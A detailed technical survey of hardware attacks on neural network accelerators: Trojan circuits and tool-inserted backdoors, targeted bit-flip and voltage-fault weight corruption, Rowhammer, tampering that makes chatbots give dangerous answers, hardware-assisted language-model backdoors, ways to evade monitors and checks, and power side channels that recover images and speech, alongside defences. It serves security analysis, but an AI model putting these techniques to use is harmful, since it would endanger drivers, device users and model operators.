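A success rate of 78% would probably be enough to mislead software that combines several frames, since the sign would be misread in most of them. But the team tested stored images and did not film a marked sign from a moving car. The trigger was 50 pixels wide in an image 200 pixels wide. On a real sign, its apparent size, angle and brightness would change as the car approached, so the success rate could be much lower.

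The Trojan in *Evil from Within* enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and added no clock cycles. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similarly small Trojan on the same type of board, which makes a network for playing-card symbols always output "hearts". With the Trojan, the circuit used 44,766 lookup tables instead of 44,704, and eight fewer flip-flops. Design tools cause differences of this size whenever they rearrange a circuit. Measuring a circuit's size is therefore little use without a clean version of the same design for comparison, and even then the difference may look normal.

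### A Trojan from the design tool

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) put the malicious logic into the tool that generates the accelerator. FINN is an open-source program that turns a trained network into an FPGA circuit, with separate hardware for each layer. The altered version adds a Trojan to the last layer while it writes the circuit's code. The attacker does not need the customer's network or training data, because the Trojan works directly on the final scores.

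It also needs no pattern in the image. A counter keeps track of the inferences and activates the Trojan either on every fifth one or permanently from the fifth one onwards. The Trojan then raises the score of one class, lowers it, or swaps the scores of two classes. These options give six configurations, which the team tested on a network that reads digits and another that classifies small photographs:

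| Change to the scores | Active | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| raise one class | every fifth time | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| raise one class | from the fifth on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| swap two classes | every fifth time | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| swap two classes | from the fifth on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| lower one class | every fifth time | 91.43% | 83.29% |
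| lower one class | from the fifth on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

At its lowest, accuracy is about 10%, because the network gives the same answer for every image and there are ten classes. The circuits needed up to 6.71% more lookup tables for the digit network and 2.50% more for the photograph network. Speed fell by at most 3.5%.

FINN can check a generated circuit by simulating it and comparing its output with the original network's. Each check covers a single input, and FINN resets the circuit before the next one, so the counter never gets past one and the circuit passes however often the engineer repeats the check. Ahmed and colleagues call this a verification gap.

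An ordinary test of the finished board would often reveal the attack. In the team's measurements, with batches of 1,000 images, most configurations lost a lot of accuracy. The smallest loss, 0.90 percentage points, would be easier to overlook. An attacker could also choose a higher count. At 30 frames a second, a count of 100,000 would delay the first error by almost an hour, and a test with 10,000 images would miss it.

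Longer tests would still be quick. The photograph accelerator processes 1,995 images a second, so it could process ten hours of camera frames in about nine minutes. If the counter returns to zero at every restart, a test with more images than the device ever processes between restarts would reach any count that could activate the Trojan in use. It would not find a Trojan triggered by a particular image, which Ahmed's team plans to study next.

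FINN-Tro and *Evil from Within* would suit different attackers. An attacker using FINN-Tro needs access to only one tool and could affect every product built with it, but cannot choose when a product fails on the road. The traffic-sign backdoor in *Evil from Within* allows a targeted attack, but requires a modified accelerator, a copy of the network, a way to load the replacement weights, and a marked sign.

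### Who could insert the circuit

Warnecke and colleagues list four kinds of possible attackers: the chip's designer, the suppliers of ready-made blocks, the factory, and anyone who intercepts the design files in transit. One attacker alone can often insert the Trojan.

The US National Security Agency's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), a guide to protecting FPGA systems in military equipment, covers threats from compromised third-party blocks, swapped configuration files and modified design tools. The agency published similar guidance for ASICs in August 2026 (NSA, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*).

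The attacker must also load the replacement weights, which could be done by breaking into the car, gaining remote access or infiltrating the company that supplies the network. Warnecke's team think that states and multinational corporations could manage the whole attack. This is plausible, but someone with so much access would have simpler ways to cause a crash. The hardware Trojan makes most sense for an attacker who wants to stay hidden for years or prepare many devices at once.

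### Changing an FPGA after sale

An attacker may not need help from anyone in the supply chain to put a Trojan in an FPGA. Someone who can replace the configuration file can add one to a device that left the factory clean. Restarting the FPGA clears configuration faults caused by radiation, but it reloads a malicious configuration file.

The usual defence is to sign the configuration file, as Tesla signs its software. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Managing Security in FPGA-Based Embedded Systems* describes the same protection for remote updates. Signing works only if the signature check is sound. In *JustSTART*, Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) found a way around this check in Xilinx's UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips by automatically testing many irregular files.

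According to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024), affected chips can load any configuration file without reporting an error if they check signatures but do not require encryption. AMD, which now owns Xilinx, recommends setting a fuse in the chip that makes encryption compulsory. *Achilles Heel in Secure Boot* (Ravi, Jati and Bhasin, 2024) reports a flaw in the signature check of the Zynq-7000, the chip family on which Ahmed's team ran FINN-Tro.

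Even a perfect signature check cannot stop FINN-Tro, because the manufacturer generates the circuit with the altered tool and signs it, believing it is correct. The signature shows only that nobody changed the file after it was signed. Manufacturers therefore also have to control the versions of their tools and design blocks, and compare the output of each design stage with its input.

### From FPGAs to ASICs

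Warnecke's team used an FPGA because it is easy to obtain and modify, but they expect the attack to work on ASICs too. Google's TPU, for example, has a similar structure, and a factory could add the same kind of weight-swapping circuit to it.

The experiment left out the part that an ASIC version would need most, a hidden way to load replacement weights. An ASIC's circuit is fixed before the attacker has seen the network, so the Trojan must receive the weights later. On the FPGA, the team loaded them with a new configuration file. A hidden loading channel is possible in an ASIC, but it could expose the Trojan and would take additional circuitry, which the figure of 0.24% does not include.

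If the Trojan is in an FPGA's configuration file and not in the chip itself, loading a clean file would remove it. The owner of an ASIC would have to replace the chip or try to keep the Trojan inactive, for example by changing the order in which the weights reach the accelerator, so that the Trojan replaces the wrong weights or none. Warnecke's team suggest reordering the weights, but note that this does not show whether a Trojan is present.

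### Known cases

No attack using a hardware Trojan in a neural network accelerator is publicly known. The best-known report of a malicious circuit in commercial hardware is Bloomberg's "Big Hack" story, and *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) notes that the story met with scepticism. The lack of known cases is only somewhat reassuring, because a successful Trojan would be hard to find.

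Criminals have successfully used cruder hardware implants. In October 2026, the French company Ledger found hidden circuits in some of its wallets, small devices that protect the keys to cryptocurrency. Martin (2026) reports in *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* that the implants read secret words from the screen and sent them over the mobile phone network. The wallets could still pass Ledger's authenticity check because the implants didn't alter the security chip that the check relies on.

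Zetter's *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (2026) reports that an authorised reseller had sold the wallets and that thieves took about $102 million from around 315 accounts. By 5 December, Ledger's competitor Trezor had found implants in three of its own devices, according to EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026).

These implants were extra parts that an owner could see after opening the case, so they are much easier to make than a change inside a chip. But they show that attackers can get altered hardware into legitimate shops without the backing of a state. The thieves had an obvious way to make money, while it is harder to see who would profit from a misread stop sign.

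### Inspecting the design and the chip

Inspectors with the accelerator's source code can look for logic that has no purpose, such as a comparison with a fixed list of addresses. Open-source designs let outsiders do this too, though FINN-Tro shows that inspecting the source is not enough if the tool adds logic later. Many commercial blocks are encrypted, so their buyers cannot inspect them.

Checking a finished ASIC for a Trojan means removing its layers and photographing them with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. One sample could be enough if the factory added the Trojan to its production masks, because every chip then contains it. But sampling can miss a few altered chips mixed in with good ones.

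Some changes to a chip may not be visible in images of it. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, examined images of four chips with features between 90 and 28 nanometres. In each chip, they found standard circuit cells that do different jobs but look the same, mostly pairs in which one cell gives the opposite output of the other. They used this to design a backdoor that gives an attacker extra access rights on a small processor. Designers can avoid these pairs with little overhead.

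The traffic-sign Trojan would be harder to hide this way, since it needs memory for its replacement weights as well as altered logic. An inspector who compares the chip with the correct layout should notice the extra cells. But if the designer or a block supplier inserted the Trojan, the layout used for comparison already includes it, and the chip will match.

### Comparing the chip with software

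The one practical way Warnecke's team see to detect their Trojan's effect is to run the same 8-bit network in software and compare many outputs. The software must round exactly as the accelerator does. Differences in rounding alone made Shin's processors disagree on about 4% of images, and such disagreements could hide a backdoor.

Comparing all the scores exactly might expose the hidden circuit even without the trigger, and would reveal more than comparing only the answers. The replacement weights are used for every image, so they should slightly change some scores for ordinary signs too.

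It would be less effective against *HAMLOCK* (2025), which splits a backdoor between the network and the chip. The altered network produces a signal when it sees the trigger, and the Trojan in the chip changes the answer only when it detects that signal. On trusted hardware, the network gives correct answers even for images with the trigger. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models. The attack succeeded in up to 99.5% of cases when the trigger was in the user's prompt, and in up to 99.9% when the model produced the trigger in its output. A test can find such a backdoor only if it runs on the delivered device and the trigger appears during the test, either in the input or in text that the model generates.

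A mismatch between chip and software does not prove that the chip is malicious, either. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes networks altered to exploit small numerical differences between unmodified processors, so that the backdoor is active on one kind of hardware but not another.

Calculating the network's last layer on the device's ordinary processor, instead of on the accelerator, could stop both main attacks described here, because the traffic-sign Trojan and FINN-Tro interfere only with that layer. This would take little work. In the traffic-sign network, the last layer needs about 44,000 multiplications, compared with more than 10 billion for the whole network. The processor could use the stored weights if the accelerator passed on the previous layer's activations. Neither team tested this safeguard. An attacker who expected it could target an earlier layer, but would probably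 have to change more weights to get the same result.

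## Attacks that choose which weights to corrupt

The traffic-sign Trojan needed only 30 replacement weights because the attackers had calculated which ones to change. An attacker who can cause hardware faults by disturbing the memory or the power supply can use a similar calculation without a malicious circuit inside the accelerator. *BARE-AI* cites an experiment in which flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. By contrast, the drone network in the BERRY experiments, with ordinary training, still completed 84% of its flights with about 900 wrong bits, an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

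### How the search works

During training, developers measure how wrong a network's answers are with a number called the loss. They calculate how the loss would change if each weight rose by one step, then adjust the weights to lower it. An attacker can use the same calculation to raise it:

estimated rise in loss = slope × change in the weight

The slope is the change in the loss per step. Suppose a network has four 8-bit weights. For each one, the attacker looks for the bit flip that would raise the loss most:

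| Weight | Value | Slope | Most harmful bit flip | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −0.002 | −128 | 0.26 |
| B | 40 | 0.010 | +64 | 0.64 |
| C | −10 | 0.003 | +128 | 0.38 |
| D | 90 | −0.001 | −128 | 0.13 |

Weight B is the best target. Flipping its top bit would subtract 128 and lower the loss, so the attacker flips the bit worth 64 instead.

The estimates are rough, because a slope is reliable only for small changes. The attacker tries the most promising flips on a copy of the network, measures the actual loss and keeps the flip that raises it most. The attacker then recalculates the slopes, because each weight's influence depends on the others. With B corrupted, the slope for A might go from −0.002 to −0.006. Flipping A's top bit would now add about 0.77 to the loss, which could make A the next target.

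Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan published this method in 2019 as the bit-flip attack. That same year, another group showed that flipping one bit in the exponent of a single floating-point weight can ruin a network.

Random errors do much less harm than targeted ones. Most hit low-order bits or weights with little influence, and their effects partly cancel out, as with random changes to an image's pixels.

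### Corrupting weights on their way to the accelerator

*Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can corrupt chosen weights without accessing the memory that stores them. In the experiments, two users shared an FPGA. One ran a neural network, and the other ran a malicious circuit that had no connection to the network's data but used the same power supply.

The network's weights travel from external memory to the accelerator in small packages, one per clock cycle. When the malicious circuit makes the voltage drop, the data moves more slowly. Suppose four packages contain the weights 5, 12, −7 and 30. If the 12 is late, it may still be on the wires when the accelerator reads the next package. The accelerator then receives 5, 12, 12 and 30, and the −7 is lost. (A real package can hold several weights.)

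The stored weights remain correct, so checking them does not reveal the attack. The attacker must disturb the transfer again each time the accelerator loads the weights. For the object detector YOLOv2, whose weights take up almost 100 MB, the attacker had to do this once for every image.

The attacker in this scenario can load any circuit into one part of the FPGA but does not control the other part or the software that manages the chip. The attacker has to know when weights are being transferred, and can find out by measuring the supply voltage that both parts share.

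Rakin and colleagues considered two levels of knowledge. An attacker who knows the network's structure and weights can search for the most damaging faults on a copy, without using the victim's chip. An attacker without this knowledge needs some test images and the network's output scores, and must test faults on the running chip. Both attackers use a search that doesn't need gradients. It starts with randomly chosen packages, combines and alters their positions, and keeps the changes that raise the loss most. After choosing one fault, it looks for the next.

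### How many faults it took

The team used the same type of board as Warnecke's group, a ZCU104. These are the results for an attacker who knows the network:

| Network | Accuracy before | Faults to ruin all answers | Accuracy after | Faults to make one class fail | Share of that class misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 90.8% | 28 | 10.9% | 14 | 99.2% |
| VGG-11 | 90.4% | 77 | 10.9% | 63 | 98.6% |
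| MobileNetV2 | 70.8% | 1 | 0.2% | 1 | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.4% | 106 | 0.2% | 13 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% | 175 | 0.2% | 20 | 100% |

ResNet-20 and VGG-11 chose among ten classes, so guessing would achieve about 10% accuracy. The other networks chose among 1,000. The fault counts are the fewest from three runs, so an attacker would often need more.

Duplications chosen by the search did far more damage than random ones. On VGG-11, 100 random duplications lowered accuracy by 0.19 percentage points, while 77 chosen ones lowered it by 79. The 2019 attack did about the same damage with 28 bit flips. Duplication probably needs more faults because it only gives a weight the value of another normal weight, whereas a bit flip can move a weight by up to 128 steps.

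A single duplicated package made MobileNetV2 useless. This is the most worrying result, because the MobileNet family is meant for small devices. The network's small size may leave it with less redundancy, but that can't be the whole explanation, since ResNet-20 has about an eighth as many weights and withstood more faults.

On ResNet-50, the 20 faults that made the network misclassify every ostrich also cut its overall accuracy to 30.6%, so checking a few reference images would probably expose the attack. That check would not expose the traffic-sign backdoor, which barely affected ordinary images. The attacker in the ostrich case also chose only which class would fail, not which wrong label the network would give it.

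### Attacking an unknown network

An attacker who did not know the weights was slower but almost as effective. On ResNet-50, 26 faults made the network misclassify every ostrich image, compared with 20 for an attacker who knew the weights. Overall accuracy fell to 47.0%. All results for this kind of attacker were measured on the FPGA.

The tests on YOLOv2, an object detector, are more relevant to driving. Researchers score object detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. Twenty faults cut the score for people from 0.60 to 0.05, and 18 cut the score for cars from 0.51 to 0.06. Cutting the average over all classes from 0.43 to 0.06 took 30 faults.

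The team found that two malicious circuits caused a fault in 85% and 59% of attempts. With the 59% circuit, the attack on all of YOLOv2's classes needed 63 faults and reduced the model's score to 0.14. In simulation, the search still worked when only 40% of attempts succeeded, but the attack on VGG-11 then needed about 195 faults on average, compared with 99 when 80% succeeded.

The search made at least 100 trials for each fault it kept, and YOLOv2 took 0.9 seconds per image on this FPGA, so finding 30 faults would take about 46 minutes even with only one image per trial. During that time the detector would often give wrong answers, which someone might notice. An attacker who could buy the same product would do better to search on their own copy.

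### Overwriting a neighbour's circuit

A shared power supply also lets an attacker corrupt the accelerator's circuit. Some FPGAs support partial reconfiguration, which replaces one part of the circuit while the rest keeps working. The file for the new circuit contains an address that determines where on the chip that circuit will go.

In *FLARE*, Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues (2025) disturbed the power supply while the FPGA was loading this address. The new circuit was then loaded in the wrong place and overwrote other users' circuits. The disturbance lasted only microseconds, which makes it harder to detect than earlier attacks that lasted milliseconds or longer. The file's checksum did not stop the attack. The damage remains until the FPGA reloads its whole configuration, as with a configuration fault caused by radiation.

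The experiments used adders and encryption circuits on a small Xilinx board, and did not include a neural network. FLARE is also much less precise than Deep-Dup and does not pick out influential weights. An accelerator with part of its circuit overwritten would probably stop or give obviously wrong answers. A watchdog timer or a reference image should catch most such cases. Scrubbing could repair the damage if it used a protected copy of the correct configuration.

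The attack is possible only if the device replaces circuits during operation, so it does not threaten a drone that configures its entire FPGA at start-up and never changes it. If a device needs partial reconfiguration, designers could at least hide its progress from other circuits. In the FLARE setup, every user could see when a file was loading, which helped the attacker time the disturbance.

### Flipping bits through nearby rows

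Rowhammer needs only a program that can read the same memory chip very often, not a malicious circuit. External memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip must refresh it regularly. Each time a program opens a row of memory cells, the neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, some bits in those neighbouring rows flip. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) attacked graphics memory that is refreshed every 32 milliseconds.

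In an earlier attack called GPUHammer, the University of Toronto team flipped one exponent bit in one of a network's weights on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. This reduced the network's accuracy from 80% to under 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*. GPUHammer caused only about 16 bit flips per gigabyte, so it was hard to hit a useful weight. GPUThor caused between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four card models with ECC switched off.

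These figures do not apply to cars and drones, whose chips may use other types of memory with different protections. An 8-bit weight also has no exponent, so one flip usually does less damage than in GPUHammer. The attacker also needs to run a program on the device, for example through a malicious app. Someone with full control of the device's software can replace the network without Rowhammer. Rowhammer is useful to an attacker whose program has limited rights, and Lin and colleagues used it to gain full control of the computer.

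### What error correction misses

NVIDIA recommends ECC against Rowhammer. On these cards, ECC adds eight check bits to every 128 bits of data. If three or more bits in such a group flip, ECC may "correct" the wrong bit and report no error.

Three flips in one group are rare. Based on the paper's averages, GPUThor's tests without ECC caused around 190,000 flips, but only 387 groups had two flips and two groups had three. An attacker would need one of these three-flip groups to contain an influential weight. ECC therefore makes it much harder, but not impossible, to corrupt a chosen weight unnoticed.

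Causing a shutdown is easier, because two flips in a group are enough. When these cards detect an error they cannot repair, they stop every running program and stay unusable until a reset. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused such a shutdown about once an hour on an A6000. The card kept working for about 10 milliseconds after detecting the error, long enough for programs to use the corrupted data. A car that relied on such a processor would need a backup able to take over immediately.

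ECC does not protect against Deep-Dup if the check happens before the weights travel to the accelerator. Sending the check bits with the weights might not help either. In the earlier example, the second 12 could arrive with correct check bits for 12, so the accelerator would find no error.

A checksum for the whole layer would reveal the change. The four weights 5, 12, −7 and 30 add up to 40, but the accelerator received 5, 12, 12 and 30, which add up to 59. The accelerator has to calculate the sum from the weights it receives, so the checksum method in the NAPER tests, which checks the stored weights, would have to move to the receiving end. An attacker who knew the checksum was a simple sum could look for faults that leave the total unchanged, so a checksum based on a secret key would be safer.

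### The hacked chatbots of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, CNN reported that hackers could make chatbots give dangerous answers by attacking the hardware they run on (Lyngaas, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The story is based on *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report by Eclypsium, which sells security products for firmware and hardware. NVIDIA helped with the demonstration, according to Garland's post on Eclypsium's website, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026).

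The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two examples. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would not notice it. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks this method of attack.

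Geller (2026) explains in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the attacks target the firmware and software of the computer running the model, so the word "hardware" is slightly misleading. The easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker who controls these can write new weights into memory without having to cause physical faults.

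The demonstrations used an NVIDIA platform for chatbots, so they do not show that a car's or drone's chip has the same weakness. Eclypsium says the problem is not limited to NVIDIA. The general idea also applies to embedded devices, but how easy the attack would be depends on the device's design. For example, a hacked host computer could load a different network onto Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, while the protected memory in Tesla's Hardware 4 should make the weights harder to overwrite.

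### Suppliers' circuits in cars and drones

Deep-Dup and FLARE assume that strangers share an FPGA, which would happen mainly in data centres. Rakin and colleagues acknowledge that in 2020 cloud companies did not yet let several customers use one FPGA at the same time. In a car or drone, a single manufacturer normally decides which circuits go on the chip, and strangers cannot rent part of it.

A drone's manufacturer may not have designed all the circuits on its FPGA. The neural network accelerator could come from one company, the video decoder from another and the radio circuit from a third. The engineers might connect the decoder only to the camera and assume it cannot affect the accelerator. Deep-Dup shows why this assumption is unsafe if the two circuits share a power supply.

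A malicious supplier would still have to fit enough extra circuitry into the decoder to cause a voltage drop, without the manufacturer noticing its size or power use. The supplier would also need a list of weights to corrupt. It could find these by buying a finished drone and testing faults on it, then add the list in a later update. Each new version of the network could make the list out of date.

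Many suppliers would have an easier option than attacking the power supply. A company that provides the circuit carrying data from memory to the accelerator can change the weights directly, as the traffic-sign Trojan does. The power supply attack is mainly useful for a circuit that has no access to the weights, and it may escape an inspection that follows only the chip's data connections.

Some FPGA products might also load third-party circuits after sale, for example to add a new type of sensor. This would be closer to the cloud scenario, particularly if the circuits came from several companies. On an ASIC, a malicious block would have to be in the original design.

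Manufacturers can prevent the attack in a safety-critical product by putting untrusted circuits on a separate chip with its own power supply. This adds expense, bulk and weight, which matters most on small drones. Inspecting the circuits is cheaper but less reliable, because design tools recognise only some of the circuits that can overload the supply. Monitoring the voltage may not work well either, because in the Deep-Dup tests the attack mostly caused smaller voltage drops than the neural network did in normal operation.

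### Making the weights harder to attack

Rakin's team also tested changes to the network and to the transfer of its weights. Larger networks were only somewhat more resistant. Quadrupling the size of ResNet-20 raised the number of faults needed to make one class fail from 14 to 21, and the same change to VGG-11 raised it from 63 to 84.

Keeping the most sensitive layers on the chip worked better, because their weights do not have to be transferred to it. In ResNet-20, 80% of the weights the search selected were in the first two layers and the last. Protecting these three layers doubled the number of faults the attack needed, to 29. For VGG-11, protecting some critical layers raised the number from 63 to 141. The attack still succeeded in both cases because the search found other weights to corrupt.

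Sending the weights in a different but fixed order did almost nothing to stop the attack. Using a new random order for each transfer worked much better against an attacker who did not know the network. With this defence, 180 faults reduced ResNet-20's accuracy only to 53.3%, whereas 28 had been enough to reduce it to 10.9%. But Rakin and colleagues cite a study in which random ordering used up to nine times as much energy and made the accelerator up to 3.7 times slower, which would be impractical for most cars and drones.

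### Monitoring the activations

*BARE-AI* (October 2026) proposes a monitor that looks for the effects of corrupted weights. Small counters in the accelerator record statistics for each layer's activations, such as how many are zero, how widely they vary and how common extreme values are. A small neural network on the chip compares these statistics with normal behaviour and raises an alarm if they look abnormal. Developers train this detector in advance, without retraining the main network.

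After an alarm, *BARE-AI* identifies the layer whose activations have changed most and moves that layer's unusual weights back towards normal values. This almost completely restored the accuracy of image networks, but only partly restored that of language models. Where a clean copy of the weights is available, reloading it would be a better repair because it restores the exact values. Neither method would stop Deep-Dup, because the stored weights stay correct during that attack.

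The monitor's reported detection accuracy is up to 98% for image networks and 74–95% for language models. In a design for a 28-nanometre chip, it added less than 4% to the area and less than 3% to the energy use. It slowed inference by about 10%, or about 6% with a lighter setting. A 10% delay would raise a network's processing time from 30 to 33 milliseconds per frame, which is nearly all of the 33.3 milliseconds available at 30 frames a second.

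To be practical in a car, the monitor must also raise few false alarms, which the detection figures do not measure. If it wrongly flagged just one clean frame in 1,000, it would raise a false alarm every 33 seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help, since corrupted weights in memory affect every frame.

An attack that changes only the answers for one class could be harder to detect than one that ruins the whole network, because most activations might stay normal. The traffic-sign Trojan would be especially hard to detect, because its weights have little effect until the trigger appears. An attacker who knows how the monitor works could also penalise unusual activations when searching for weights to corrupt, accepting a few more faults to lower the chance of detection. The *BARE-AI* tests included attacks that adapt to the defence, but a product would need testing against attackers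 who have studied its own detector.

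## Recovering speech and images from an FPGA's power use

A circuit that shares a power supply with a neural network accelerator can disturb the accelerator and can also measure the small voltage changes that the accelerator causes. These changes depend on the numbers being processed. In *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Meyers (2026) used these measurements to reconstruct small images and single spoken words. The measurements also revealed faults in the accelerator.

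### Measuring voltage without a probe

A chip draws extra current whenever its bits change. If a register holds 5 (00000101) and the next number is 4 (00000100), one bit changes. If the next number is −6 (11111010) instead, all eight change, so the chip draws more current and the supply voltage dips a little further.

Lower voltage slows every signal on the chip, and ordinary FPGA logic can measure this delay. One common sensor sends a clock signal down a chain of delay elements and records how far it gets in a fixed time. At normal voltage it might pass 40 elements, and during a dip only 37. Repeating this measurement 100 million times a second produces a voltage trace.

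For speech, Meyers used a newer sensor that sends a signal along many ordinary wires of slightly different length and counts how many wire ends the signal has reached. This sensor needs no special chain, so it is harder to spot in a design. It is also more sensitive. In a direct comparison, 70.5% of the words reconstructed with it were recognisable, against 60.0% with the older type.

*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes similar attacks on FPGAs in Amazon's cloud, where the attacker has no physical access.

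### Inferring the network's structure

Large networks rarely fit on an FPGA all at once, so the tool FINN reuses hardware, a technique called folding. If a layer has 64 artificial neurons and the circuit has 16 processing elements, each element computes four neurons in turn. A wide folded layer can therefore look like a narrow one in the voltage trace.

Meyers trained a classifier on power traces from one PYNQ-Z1, a small Xilinx board, and used it to attack a second board of the same type. The tests covered 26 combinations of network and folding. A classifier trained only on unfolded networks identified the number of neurons in folded layers in 44% of cases. Identifying the folding first raised this to 100% in the example with a folding factor of four.

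That result is limited because the classifier chose among only four neuron counts (16, 20, 32 and 64). An attacker facing an unknown design would have to prepare for many more possibilities. The method identified the folding with at least 93% accuracy between 0 and 70 °C, even though all the training traces came from a board at room temperature.

### Reconstructing images

To recover images, the attacker first runs a copy of the accelerator on known images and records a voltage trace for each. A second neural network, the generator, learns to turn these traces back into images. It can then reconstruct an unknown image from a single trace.

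Meyers and co-workers attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, on two public collections of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Each has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The team measured success by testing whether a classifier still recognised the reconstructed images and by calculating a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images.

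| Board attacked | Images | Originals recognised | Reconstructions recognised | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PYNQ-Z1, 25 °C | digits | 98.7% | 96.4% | 0.62 |
| PYNQ-Z1, 0 °C | digits | 98.7% | 96.0% | 0.59 |
| PYNQ-Z1, 70 °C | digits | 98.7% | 94.6% | 0.57 |
| PYNQ-Z1, network with different weights | digits | 98.9% | 92.9% | 0.57 |
| PYNQ-Z1, 25 °C | clothing | 88.0% | 65.0% | 0.38 |
| ZCU104 | digits | 98.9% | 55.1% | 0.49 |
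| ZCU104, same board as in training | digits | 98.9% | 73.0% | 0.60 |

(The team trained two versions of the generator, and the table gives the higher recognition rate.)

The fourth row shows that the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's weights. The drop from 73.0% to 55.1% on the larger ZCU104 shows that differences between two boards of the same type can greatly affect the results.

Recognition rates probably overstate how well the attack recovers images. A generator trained only on digits tends to produce digit-like images, so a recognisable 7 does not prove that it recovered the details of that particular 7. The results for clothing are clearly worse, and they are a better guide to how the attack would handle more detailed pictures. Even the clothing pictures have only 784 pixels, while a one-megapixel camera frame has over 1,000 times as many.

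### Reconstructing speech

The speech experiments used Google's Speech Commands collection. It has 105,829 one-second clips from 2,618 speakers, and each clip contains one of 35 words, such as "yes", "left" or "seven". The team recorded ten traces per clip, or about a million in total. The main target was a network that receives each clip as an 80 × 81 spectrogram, a grid of pitch and time.

The generator compresses a trace into 256 numbers and then expands them into a spectrogram. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step, sharpens the result. Standard software then converts the spectrogram into sound.

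On a PYNQ-Z2 board, the speech network recognised 81.0% of the words reconstructed from single traces, compared with 92.2% of the originals. Guessing would get 2.9% right. The similarity score was 0.80. On the ZCU104, the network recognised 62.7% of the words reconstructed from single traces and 73.8% of those reconstructed from the average of ten, but an attacker would normally get only one trace of each private utterance.

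Meyers reports that a human listener can understand the reconstructed words, so the attack recovers more than a label for the word. But the thesis gives no results from a formal listening test and does not measure whether a listener could identify the speaker. The recordings are also isolated words rather than sentences. A second target, which received the raw sound wave instead of a spectrogram, was much harder to attack. The reconstructions had roughly the right loudness at the right times, but the network recognised at most 35.8% of them.

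Ordinary conversation contains thousands of different words, so the team also tested words the generator had not been trained on. They repeated the training seven times, leaving out five of the 35 words each time, and then tested all 35. On average, the network recognised 74.4% of the reconstructions, but the generator had been trained on 30 of the 35 words. If it did as well as before on those 30, the network recognised only about 35% of its reconstructions of the five new words.

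The speech attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's exact weights, and the thesis reports no test in which the generator was trained on one board and used to attack another. A real attack could be less accurate if the attacker lacked the exact weights or had to train the generator on a different board.

### Inputs and weights

An attacker who recovers an input learns what someone said or what a camera saw, and one who recovers the weights gets a copy of the network. Inputs change with every inference, so the attacker has one chance to record each, but the weights stay the same, so the attacker can take as many measurements as time allows.

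Attackers usually recover a weight by guessing its value, predicting the power use and comparing the prediction with measurements. Suppose the chip multiplies the known inputs 3, 10 and 20 by a secret weight, and draws more power the more 1s there are in the binary result. If the weight is 5, the results are 15, 50 and 100, which contain four, three and three 1s. If it is 6, the results are 18, 60 and 120, which contain two, four and four. Power use that is higher for the first input than for the other two therefore points to 5. In practice, noise hides this pattern, so the attacker needs a huge number of measurements.

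*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of such attacks and defences, describes an attack on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano that recovered weights from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The attack took about 15 million traces, recorded over ten days with a probe close to the chip.

Accelerators are harder targets. Potluri and Koushanfar (2024), in *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, give the example of a Google TPU with 256 × 256 processing elements, where the power used for one weight is masked by the power used for 65,535 others. An attacker who controls the inputs can try to choose ones that make only one element do any real work. Meyers's generator doesn't have to separate the multiplications, because it learns how a whole trace relates to a whole picture. Its task is also easier because digits and words have familiar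 shapes, whereas weights look much more random.

### What leaks from a voice device, a car or a drone

Input recovery would do the most harm in a voice device. Many such devices listen continuously for a wake word, so their accelerator processes private speech that the device never stores or sends. A hidden sensor in another supplier's circuit could record traces of this speech without access to the microphone. The sensor would still need a way to send the traces out, so it would be more dangerous in a radio circuit than in, say, a display controller.

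The experiments used FPGAs, but many voice devices use fixed chips (ASICs), such as those with Arm's Ethos-U55. On an ASIC, the sensor would have to be part of the original design, or the attacker would need a probe. Someone who can attach a probe to a voice device could usually hide a microphone in it instead.

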